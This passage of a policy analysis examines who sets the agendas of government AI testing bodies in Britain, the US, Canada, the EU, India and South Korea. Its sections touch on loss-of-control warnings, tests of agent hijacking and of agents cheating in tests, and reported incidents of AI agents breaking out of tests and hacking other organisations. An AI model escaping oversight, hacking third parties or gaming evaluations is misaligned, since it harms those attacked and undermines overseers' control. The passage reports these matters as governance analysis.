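The inquiry's subject may still have played a part. Effects on work were part of the warning that Sunak remembered from the company leaders in 2023, but they were not among the serious risks that Kyle listed in 2025. A team whose sponsor judges it on weapons and cyberattacks has little reason to prioritise a meeting about employment. A committee can summon witnesses, so Byrne could demand a date, but it can't commission a study from the institute or put jobs on its work programme. Under long-standing government guidance, civil servants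 who give evidence to committees do so on behalf of their ministers.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

The institute had much less trouble reaching the prime minister. On Sunday 29 November its two directors sent Burnham a four-page letter, which the institute published the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read the letter's main conclusion to a committee of MPs, which was that AI may outrun human control if development continues as it is. The directors believed this but remained "highly uncertain".

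Their reasoning had two parts, according to The Straits Times. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, so the prospect of systems that improve themselves without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Current safety techniques also have significant limitations, and there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems. If both are true, the gap between what AI can do and what people can control may widen quite suddenly.

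Burnham gave the letter great weight. He told the MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, and that he wanted the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails for it: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good. Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. He gave the institute more work by asking it to publish details of new international standards and by offering its expertise to companies and other countries.

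This is probably a case of a body setting its sponsor's agenda, but the prime minister didn't need much persuading, because he already had other reasons to pay attention to AI. Narayan had told an audience in October that AI would be a central focus of Britain's G20 presidency. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. The week before, a cyberattack, apparently aided by AI tools, had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) links the prime minister's warning to both the attack and the letter.

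It is also unclear who had the idea for the letter. The directors may have decided on their own initiative that Burnham needed a warning, or his office may have asked for one to take to the committee the next day. A request from his office would make the letter closer to a commission, with the institute supplying authority for something the prime minister already wanted to say. Both accounts could be partly true, since Burnham's office described conversations with the institute over the preceding days.

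A sceptic could add that the institute gains from alarming its sponsor, as Niskanen's theory of government bureaus would predict. This objection is slightly weaker because the directors stress their own uncertainty and because the Budget had already provided more money for testing frontier AI. Their argument also deserves an answer on its merits, whoever benefits from it.

Loss of control was one of the four priorities in 2023. The press release that renamed the institute did not mention it, but the institute kept working on it. When an MP asked in February 2026 how the government was preparing for a loss of control, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to the institute's research. By the end of November, loss of control was at the top of the prime minister's agenda. In this case, at least, the experts seem to have kept studying a neglected subject until their sponsor wanted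 it studied.

They could do this because Kyle had kept the subject in the remit, even if he gave it less attention. A team is unlikely to collect enough evidence for a four-page letter about discrimination if ministers have told it not to focus on that.

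## Who decides what the US government's AI testing centre studies?

The Commerce Secretary has formal authority over the American government's AI testing centre (the US centre), but in 2026 White House officials began making some of its most important decisions, including whether it could publish. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that mostly works on measurement and technical standards. Congress did not create the centre, so presidents and commerce secretaries have been able to change its remit without a vote in Congress, and it has had three names since 2023.

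### From safety to innovation

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the first international AI summit in Britain. Capacity (2025), a telecoms news outlet, describes the institute's original task as creating measures that businesses could use to test AI systems before releasing them. The Commerce Department also wanted it to help develop ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to study AI's emerging risks and known effects.

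The institute helped carry out President Biden's executive order on AI, in which the White House warned that AI had already deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and health care. The warning set policy for the whole government, not a work programme for one small institute, but it gave researchers there some backing for studying bias, as the UK institute's founding paper did in Britain.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. On 3 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement quoted by Executive Gov, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". CIO Dive reported that he also wanted the centre to look for vulnerabilities and threats in systems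 "developed in the U.S. and abroad".

Lutnick's complaint describes the old institute poorly. The institute had no power to regulate or censor anyone, and companies had given it access to their models voluntarily. But his department did narrow the centre's remit. It told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and listed cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons as examples, but not bias.

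In November 2024, while Biden was still president, the institute had already set up a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and other agencies to test models for national security risks. Lutnick made this existing work most of the institute's remit, as Kyle had done in Britain four months earlier.

### Five focus areas and a presidential plan

By March 2026 the centre's managers were describing its purpose quite differently. In slides for a committee of outside advisers, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre:

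- spreading the use of AI through the American economy
- shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI
- tracking competition between the United States and China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Only the last two are mainly about danger. The first two would give the centre an interest in people adopting AI, which is awkward for an organisation that might have to report that a product is unsafe. An official could reasonably answer that good testing helps adoption because businesses won't adopt systems they don't trust, but that argument only works when the results are reassuring.

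The slides also match NIST's projects to items in America's AI Action Plan, a list of more than 90 policies that the White House released in July 2025. The plan names NIST in more than 25 of them.

| Item in the Action Plan | What NIST linked to it | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the science of evaluating AI models | Tests of how easily attackers can hijack AI agents; research on agents that cheat in tests | The US centre |
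| Build and maintain national security evaluations | Tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities | The US centre, with other agencies |
| Evaluate Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship | Reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek | The US centre |
| Measure how much AI raises productivity | Pilot projects in manufacturing and cybersecurity; meetings on barriers to adoption in other industries | NIST, including the US centre |
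| Remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework | A revised framework, still unfinished in March 2026 | NIST |

A match like this doesn't prove that the plan caused the project. The centre published its first experiments on hijacking AI agents in January 2025, six months before the plan. Its staff, or NIST's managers, evidently found an item in the plan that fitted work already under way. Agencies often do this when a new government takes office, and it can protect a good project.

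The tests of Chinese models for political content are a much clearer case of a sponsor choosing the question. The instruction is very specific, and nothing in the institute's founding mission resembled it. Two months after the plan came out, the centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it compared them with. The finding is useful and may well be sound, but a test made from Beijing's narratives can't show whether an American model favours an American party, company or government.

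Under the same plan, therefore, the centre is to look for one country's propaganda while NIST is to remove misinformation from its general guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework. Many organisations use this voluntary guide to decide what to check before they deploy an AI system. Removing a subject from the guide gives companies that follow it one less reason to check for that subject, though it doesn't stop anyone from studying it. NIST's staff will also know which proposals their sponsor is unlikely to welcome. They would have learned the same thing when the National Science Foundation cancelled misinformation grants.

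The item on productivity is also one-sided, so NIST's agenda covers AI's effects on work mainly as benefits. A researcher could accurately measure and report how much faster an office works with AI without finding out whether the office had dismissed anyone.

NIST still did some broader research outside the centre. Its Information Technology Laboratory had a programme on the positive and negative effects of AI systems in use. NIST also ended its presentation by asking the advisers which areas of AI they were interested in that it had not covered. An adviser could have suggested discrimination, but NIST would not have been obliged to act on the suggestion.

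### Two directors in one spring

Lutnick's department first chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. In April 2026, while Burns was still going through the hiring process, the department picked Chris Fall instead, according to The Daily Signal. An official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. An Associated Press article that ABC News carried in November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says the department hired a director and fired him within days.

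The two accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job, but both show that the department can replace a director almost immediately. Its reasons for replacing Burns are unclear. Earlier in the year, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". This might have counted against Burns, who had worked there, but the department did not cite it.

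Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that a department official then said the appointment had been temporary from the outset. The department's April announcement had simply called Fall the "next Director". NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and officials expected to name a permanent head within weeks.

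The centre still had no permanent director by November. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, and so has less time for the centre's work programme and less standing to defend it. A permanent director might not have resisted the White House either, but would have been the obvious person to do so.

### An order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It invites companies to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before a wider release, and provides for classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), Trump gave this job to the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The NSA's director decides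 when to share results with developers and researchers.

The US centre was already doing similar work. Fortune (2026) reported that by May it had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, some of them on unreleased models. Some officials thought the order had given the centre's job to a new group.

A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the article names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. The centre could keep testing models and sharing results inside government. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, replied that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort",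 but didn't explain the pause.

The officials were reportedly worried that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. This is a serious reason for keeping some results secret, since a detailed account of what a model can break into might help an attacker choose one, but a weaker reason for stopping everything. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, supported classified work on security but asked the White House in a letter on 26 June to let the centre publish where possible. He pointed out that its reports on Chinese models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

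Those were also the reports the Action Plan had called for. The plan provides for publication only "as appropriate", so the pause didn't strictly contradict it. But one part of the administration had told the centre to warn the public about Chinese AI, and another then stopped it from publishing the warnings.

The pause may also affect what the centre studies. If only security agencies read the results, the staff will naturally favour questions those agencies ask. A study of how AI agents fail in hospitals or offices is much less useful when no hospital or office can see it. The reported instruction did not tell anyone to drop such studies, but it could still discourage them.

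Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The Associated Press found in November that the centre was still not publishing its research, five months into what officials had called a pause.

### How "super intelligence" entered the name

The centre's third name came from Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their websites, reports and other communications. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented this as the start of a new era. NIST changed its main AI page, now NIST's *Super intelligence*, on 30 September. By 12 October Reuters was calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

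The order probably authorised the new name, but it doesn't fully explain the wording. Swapping the terms alone would have produced a "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". Somebody also added "Advancing" and moved "Innovation" ahead of "Standards". These changes might reflect the administration's priorities, or just a wish to keep an acronym that sounded like the old one.

No public reason has emerged for the centre's change of name. On the wider renaming of AI, Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico as saying that Trump wanted to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development", which is the reporters' interpretation rather than an official explanation.

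The order changed little about the centre's legal remit. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the order changed terminology but not which technologies federal law covers. The order also left existing laws and contracts unchanged. Trump asked his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and changes to existing laws, and those could matter more. For example, a definition limited to the most powerful systems might exclude ordinary hiring software from what the centre studies.

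### Reporting to the White House

Kratsios may have gained a more direct role in the centre several months before that order. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to manage the centre with him. That would have been around April, when the department was also replacing Burns with Fall. If the report is right, Cairncross was already one of the centre's managers when he helped stop its publications in June.

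According to the same report, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions on AI.

On 8 November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, citing two former government officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and they may describe the same change at different stages, but in both the centre moves closer to the White House. An informal arrangement is harder for Congress to examine, because a formal transfer would normally produce a document naming the person in charge.

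The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Its statement said that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force and would ensure continued American leadership in the technology. He had also commissioned a report on the technology's risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. So the administration responded to questions about one AI risk body by pointing to work it had given to another. Trump announced the Force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

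Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could politicise decisions on cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make these decisions. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

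The UK institute's letter to Burnham showed that the supporters have a point, but the institute published that letter the next day. The US centre could influence the president just as much in private, and outsiders would not know whether its experts had persuaded him or had learned to tell him what he wanted to hear.

It is also unclear which part of the White House the centre would have to please. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described influence over AI policy spreading to a wider group of officials as David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two architects of that policy, withdrew from it. Axios named Lutnick among those in charge "for now". In October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy across the government. The centre had no permanent director to play its sponsors against one another, as centres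 with several sponsors can sometimes do.

### How much money does the centre have?

Published figures for the centre's budget range from $10 million to $100 million a year, mainly because some are appropriations and others are proposed authorisations. Congress usually authorises how much an agency may receive, then appropriates the money in a separate step. For the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, Congress appropriated "up to $10 million", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The $20 million and $100 million figures come from proposed authorisations.

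The department could spend up to $10 million, so it may have spent less. The Associated Press puts the yearly allocation at $10 million and estimates that this is about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. A temporary spending law has covered the start of the new fiscal year. Such laws usually continue the previous year's rates, so the figure has probably not changed much.

The centre has so little money that every new task is likely to displace an old one. A sponsor who adds the tracking of Chinese AI to the work programme can leave the staff to remove something else. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one large developer doesn't see it as much of a threat.

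### What H.R. 9363 would put into law

A House bill, H.R. 9363, would give the centre a remit that a commerce secretary could not rewrite alone. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, sponsored it, and the House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. The text prepared for that vote, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the old acronym, CAISI, but with the S now standing for "Security".

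The committee's version requires the centre's director to:

- evaluate and improve defences against attacks on AI systems, such as tampering, theft of models and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards)
- let companies volunteer their systems for tests of risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats
- evaluate systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries
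- support voluntary standards and check whether companies adopt them
- compare American progress in AI with that of foreign adversaries

Most of this would turn the centre's existing security work into legal duties. The listed duties do not include spreading AI through the economy, the first focus area in the March slides, although the centre would have to support American leadership in AI. Neither discrimination nor loss of control appears by name.

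The bill still gives the director considerable discretion. The centre would measure AI risks "including" those to national and economic security, so it could study other risks too. The director could also evaluate any AI system he or she considers relevant. This is close to an own-initiative power, and a determined director could probably use it to test a hiring tool for bias. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, and the bill provides no fixed term or protection against dismissal, so a secretary who disliked the bias study could replace the director.

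Publication would be optional, since the director "may" release an evaluation when he or she thinks it appropriate, subject as far as practicable to NIST's usual review. This would at least give the decision to a named person at the centre. It might not have prevented the pause of June 2026, because White House officials could still press the director not to publish, and the director could legally agree.

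Companies would have more control over what the public learns. The centre could not release information from a developer without the developer's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. There is a good argument for these limits, because testing would remain voluntary and a company that feared publicity or a lawsuit might refuse to share an unreleased model.

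They would affect American and Chinese models differently, though. If the centre found the same security flaw in an unreleased American model and in a Chinese model that anyone can download, it could publish the Chinese result without asking anyone. It would need permission to publish the American result if that revealed things the developer had shared in confidence. Even if the centre tested both countries' models equally, its public reports could make the Chinese models look much worse.

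Each year the Commerce Secretary would have to send two congressional committees the centre's budget and a description of its goals, priorities and measures of success. The director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council and to Kratsios's office. If such a law had been in force in 2026, some contact with the White House would have been ordinary and visible.

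The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the recent appropriation, though Congress would still have to provide the money. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially recruited technical experts. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, supported a higher budget and promised to work on the figure.

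The centre's legal remit would expire five years after the bill became law. If the bill became law in early 2027, the remit would end in early 2032, before the last of the six authorised years was over. An end date gives Congress a reason to update a remit that might be outdated by then, but a future majority that disliked the centre could let the remit lapse by doing nothing.

After committee approval, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate, and Obernolte expected to settle the funding before the House vote. He was also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a broader draft that would establish the centre in law and override many state AI laws. Members of Congress who want to protect the centre's remit might then have to give up state rules on harms it doesn't study.

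## How do other governments and the EU set the agenda?

Neither Britain nor the United States has a law that specifies which risks its AI testing body must study. The European Union does, and its rules also let a panel of outside experts issue warnings without being asked. Canada and India have no such law, but both governments pay outside researchers to propose projects, which gives people other than ministers some say over what gets studied.

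### Canada's two research programmes

The Canadian government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 under its industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The Government of Canada (2025) describes two streams of research. CIFAR, a research charity in Toronto, runs the "investigator-led" stream, in which researchers propose the projects. The National Research Council, the government's own research organisation, leads the "government-directed" stream.

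The Canadian government set aside C$50 million for AI safety, according to *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024). It gave C$27 million of this to CIFAR (*A year of impact for AI safety in Canada*, CIFAR, 2026). That leaves C$23 million for the National Research Council's projects and the AI Safety Institute's other costs.

The government has described the National Research Council's programme mainly in terms of government priorities, such as cybersecurity and national security. CIFAR's researchers chose more varied subjects. Its first ten projects received $100,000 each, and iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* mentions work on misinformation, on models that memorise private information, and on the hidden reasons behind a model's decisions. Later in 2025, CIFAR funded two larger projects, one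 on fake evidence in courts and one on AI tools that work worse for speakers of some dialects. These brought the year's total to $2.4 million. So Canada began funding new research on bias in the same year that Peter Kyle excluded bias from the UK institute's work.

The two programmes overlap. One CIFAR project is building a tool to detect foreign interference, which would fit easily into a government-directed programme. The government named election interference and disinformation among the risks at the institute's launch, according to Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The researchers may have guessed what their sponsor wanted or simply agreed with it.

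The academics who co-direct CIFAR's programme also set limits on what it would study. In February 2025 they said it would start with known and emerging risks and leave the possibility of human extinction for later. They ruled out research on AI's environmental impact, according to Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. No minister had to impose these limits, but environmental research was excluded as fully as if one had.

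A foreign institute has since influenced the programme as well. In July 2025 Canada joined the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK institute that pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 CIFAR announced that it would commit $1 million, with up to $165,000 a year for each of four Canadian projects (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Canadian researchers still proposed these projects, but the British-led fund had chosen the subject. That subject matters for today's chatbots as well as for much more powerful systems, so the choice doesn't quite contradict what the co-directors said a year earlier.

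In June 2026 a new national strategy promised a combined total of more than $200 million to the institute and three of Canada's main AI research centres (McLauchlan, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, 2026). Those centres also train researchers and help companies use AI, so the total is a poor guide to spending on safety. In October the AI minister, Evan Solomon, travelled to London, where Canada and the United Kingdom renewed their partnership on AI "security" (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026).

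### What European law requires the AI Office to examine

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its power to demand access to the most advanced models took effect on 2 August 2026. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff at that point, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The Act's strictest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", so the definition of that term largely determines what the AI Office examines. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm public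 health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the products that companies build on the model. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Fundamental rights include freedom from discrimination, so as written this covers more than the UK institute's current remit. But it might not cover a model that marks down job applicants for their surnames. Much weaker models have the same fault, so a developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities.

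The Act deals with hiring software separately, as a "high-risk" use of AI, and leaves most of the checking to national authorities. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), a package of amendments, postponed them to December 2027. It also gave the AI Office sole charge of more products, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. European law therefore does require checks for discrimination, but they will start later than planned, and bodies other than the AI Office will often carry them out.

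A voluntary code of practice narrows the AI Office's attention further. Developers who follow it must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Developers should also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they decide what to look for. Carey (2025) criticises this in *Regulating Uncertainty*, arguing that the Act uses "systemic risk" as a stand-in for general uncertainty about AI, then leaves private companies to work out what the term covers. He also sees a gap between the rules for models and the rules for the systems built from them, because a harmful product may escape close oversight if it isn't on the high-risk list.

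This criticism is fair, though a closed list would have problems too. Lawmakers finished the Act in 2024 and could hardly have listed every danger that AI agents would pose two years later. An open definition lets the AI Office ask about a new danger without waiting for an amendment. However, a company has little reason to look for a fifth risk that would cost it money.

### An expert panel that can act unasked

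The Act also provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 after an open call for applications. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives them renewable two-year terms and requires at least four-fifths to come from the EU or a few closely associated countries. They may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation.

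The Commission can dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality, but those rules don't cover disagreement with policy. David Nutt had no such protection on the British drugs council. The Commission still decides who gets a second term, so a member who wants one has a reason not to cause it too much trouble.

The choice of experts also affects what the panel is likely to notice. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists capability testing, cyberattacks, misuse and the measurement of computing power among the experts' fields, but not discrimination or employment. The rules do allow for expertise in equality and fundamental rights "as appropriate", and the members include several lawyers and ethicists. Yoshua Bengio, who led one of CIFAR's first ten projects in Canada and chairs the International AI Safety Report, is also a member. Bodies in different countries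 may choose similar risks partly because they draw on the same people.

Members can prepare a "qualified alert" on their own initiative at any time. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, they need reason to suspect one of two things:

- that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU
- that a model meets the legal conditions for systemic risk, for example because its training passed the computing threshold

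A majority of the members must support the alert, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to demand documents, evaluate the model, require changes, or close the alert without acting. The European Commission's *Recital 163*, part of the Act's preamble, describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but Article 90 only says that the Commission "may" use its powers. The panel's rules require the AI Office to give reasons if it refuses to get information from a developer for the panel, but not if it closes an alert.

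The panel may act without being asked, but the Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, not for alerts they prepare themselves. An alert needs solid evidence about a particular model, and the people gathering it nearly all have other jobs. The alert procedure also suits risks from a single model better than gradual effects of AI as a whole. A member who thinks AI will slowly push young people out of office work, for example, would struggle to name one model that poses a concrete risk. Members may also start other tasks on their own initiative, such as advising on how to evaluate models, but these must still support enforcement of the Act.

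The European Group on Ethics might be a better place to raise broader concerns. It advises the Commission on request or on its own initiative, but it can't send the AI Office a qualified alert. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published in November 2026, covers safety, security and human agency.

So far the panel and the AI Office seem to have set the agenda together. After a special meeting in October about AI systems that had escaped their developers' control, members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. In November the AI Office presented its priorities and invited members to suggest topics "for discussion with the AI Office", according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel then discussed evaluations and the code's four risks, with "socio-technical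 risks" added to manipulation. Socio-technical risks could include discrimination or effects on work, if a panel member pushes for those topics.

### India starts from different risks

India's AI Safety Institute is a hub-and-spoke network in which a government hub sets themes and universities, start-ups and other partners take up projects. The institute belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme that also aims to spread the benefits of AI. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser describes the institute's purpose as research based on Indian data and suited to India's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. IndiaAI wants the institute to develop safety approaches relevant to the developing world.

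The mission had picked its first eight projects before the institute existed. A government answer to the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2024), gives their themes:

- making models forget particular data
- generating synthetic data
- reducing bias
- ethical frameworks
- protecting privacy
- explaining AI decisions
- testing AI governance
- auditing algorithms

Neither weapons nor loss of control is on the list, but bias has a theme to itself.

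A second round drew more than 400 proposals, and the mission chose five with advice from an expert committee, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). Three are about detecting deepfakes, one is about gender bias in AI tools for farming, and one is about testing language models for security flaws. By March 2026, the official magazine New India Samachar (2026) was describing ten themes for this work.

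The government's stated aim of serving Indian conditions probably explains much of the difference. Access to models may also explain some of it. A university can check a public chatbot for bias in Hindi without the developer's help, but testing whether an unreleased model would help with biological weapons requires the developer's cooperation and secure facilities. Because officials publish the themes before anyone applies, a researcher who worries most about loss of control may never send a proposal. If the mission published the subjects of the 400 proposals, outsiders could see whether Indian researchers had wanted to study something else.

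### Legal duties and ministers' discretion

South Korea has a law covering its AI safety institute, but the law leaves the science minister in charge. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the minister to run an institute but doesn't require one. The tasks it lists are broad, such as analysing risks and developing ways to evaluate AI, so a minister could move the work from bias to cyberattacks without amending the Act.

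| Body | Sponsor | Who approves the work | May it act unasked? | Main risks | Latest change (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: CIFAR programme | Industry department | CIFAR | Researchers propose projects, within limits | Misinformation, privacy, bias, alignment | Four projects funded through the UK-led alignment fund |
| Canada: National Research Council programme | Industry department | The government | No | Cybersecurity, national security | New strategy promised the institute more money |
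| EU AI Office | European Commission | The Commission, within the AI Act | Yes | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | Enforcement powers began |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | The AI Office, for paid tasks | Yes, including alerts by majority vote | The same four, plus socio-technical risks | First members appointed |
| India's institute | IndiaAI Mission | The mission, with expert advice | Partners propose projects on set themes | Bias, deepfakes, privacy | Ten themes listed |
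| South Korea's institute | Science ministry | The minister, within tasks set by law | No separate right in the Act | Left open by the Act | AI Basic Act took effect |

A legal duty makes it harder for a sponsor to drop a subject from study. Kyle took bias out of the UK institute's work with a press release. The Commission would need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to take fundamental rights out of the EU's definition. All three do sometimes agree to weaken the Act. The package that delayed the rules on hiring software took about eight months from proposal to law and came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. But opponents could read the text and lobby against it before the vote, a chance the British critics never had.

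The law does much less to prevent neglect, since a subject can stay in it for years without anyone working on it. An office with 36 evaluators has to choose which duties come first, and the Act doesn't rank them. The 2026 amendments call for "adequate" staff and money, but only in the preamble and subject to the normal budget process. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission faced criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. An open letter the following month criticized the most demanding rules for relying on what companies declare about themselves and called for the EU to build the capacity to check, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

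Legal wording can also keep a new danger off the agenda. When AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and hacked other organisations, it was unclear whether the EU's AI Act covered the incidents, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. The AI Office sent its questions anyway, but a company might contest them. British ministers did not face this problem in October, when they told the UK institute to work on incidents involving AI agents.

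Canada and India show that a government can support research on bias without a legal duty to. Their agendas are broad because their current sponsors are content with that, and a new minister could narrow them as quickly as Kyle did. The EU's arrangement should matter most when the Commission loses interest in a subject, or finds it awkward because it also wants Europeans to use more AI. That hasn't really happened yet. The panel's most visible work has been on loss of control, which the Commission was already investigating. An alert about a risk the Commission would rather leave alone would better test the panel's independence.

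## Who decides what international AI panels may assess?

Governments can control an international panel by setting its scope, choosing its members or approving its text. They influence all three on the UN's climate panel, where they agree on each report's outline, nominate experts and approve the summary line by line. The two main international panels on AI can publish without any government's approval, but governments decided each panel's purpose and had a large say in who would lead it or sit on it. A third body, the international network of government testing institutes, belongs entirely to governments.

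### A commission from Bletchley

The International AI Safety Report began at a summit the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 29 countries and the European Union agreed to support a report on the state of the science. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) gives the planned report a "narrowly defined scope" covering the latest research on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The report would summarise existing research and identify priorities for new work, but not recommend policies.

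Britain also chose the chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. This mattered because the chair makes the final decisions on the report's scope, writers and wording, under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Those procedures formally covered only the first edition, but the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a page that officials updated in July 2025, still presents them as the rules.

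Governments nominate people to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. An adviser who disagrees with the near-final version can have the objection printed in a footnote or appendix, but can't block a sentence. The United States attended the Bletchley summit but isn't on the 2026 edition's list of countries that nominated advisers. American academics still helped write that edition, because the chair picks the writers and doesn't need their governments' consent.

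Britain provides most of the secretariat too. Nine of the 14 staff named in the 2026 edition work at the UK institute, and the other five at Mila, the Quebec research institute Bengio founded. A press release from the International AI Safety Report describes the UK institute's role as "operational support", but under the 2024 procedures the secretariat also advises the chair on whom to recruit as writers, sets up the advisory panel and coordinates edits after the panel has commented. British officials can't overrule Bengio, but they have many chances to make suggestions.

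### What the 2026 edition left out

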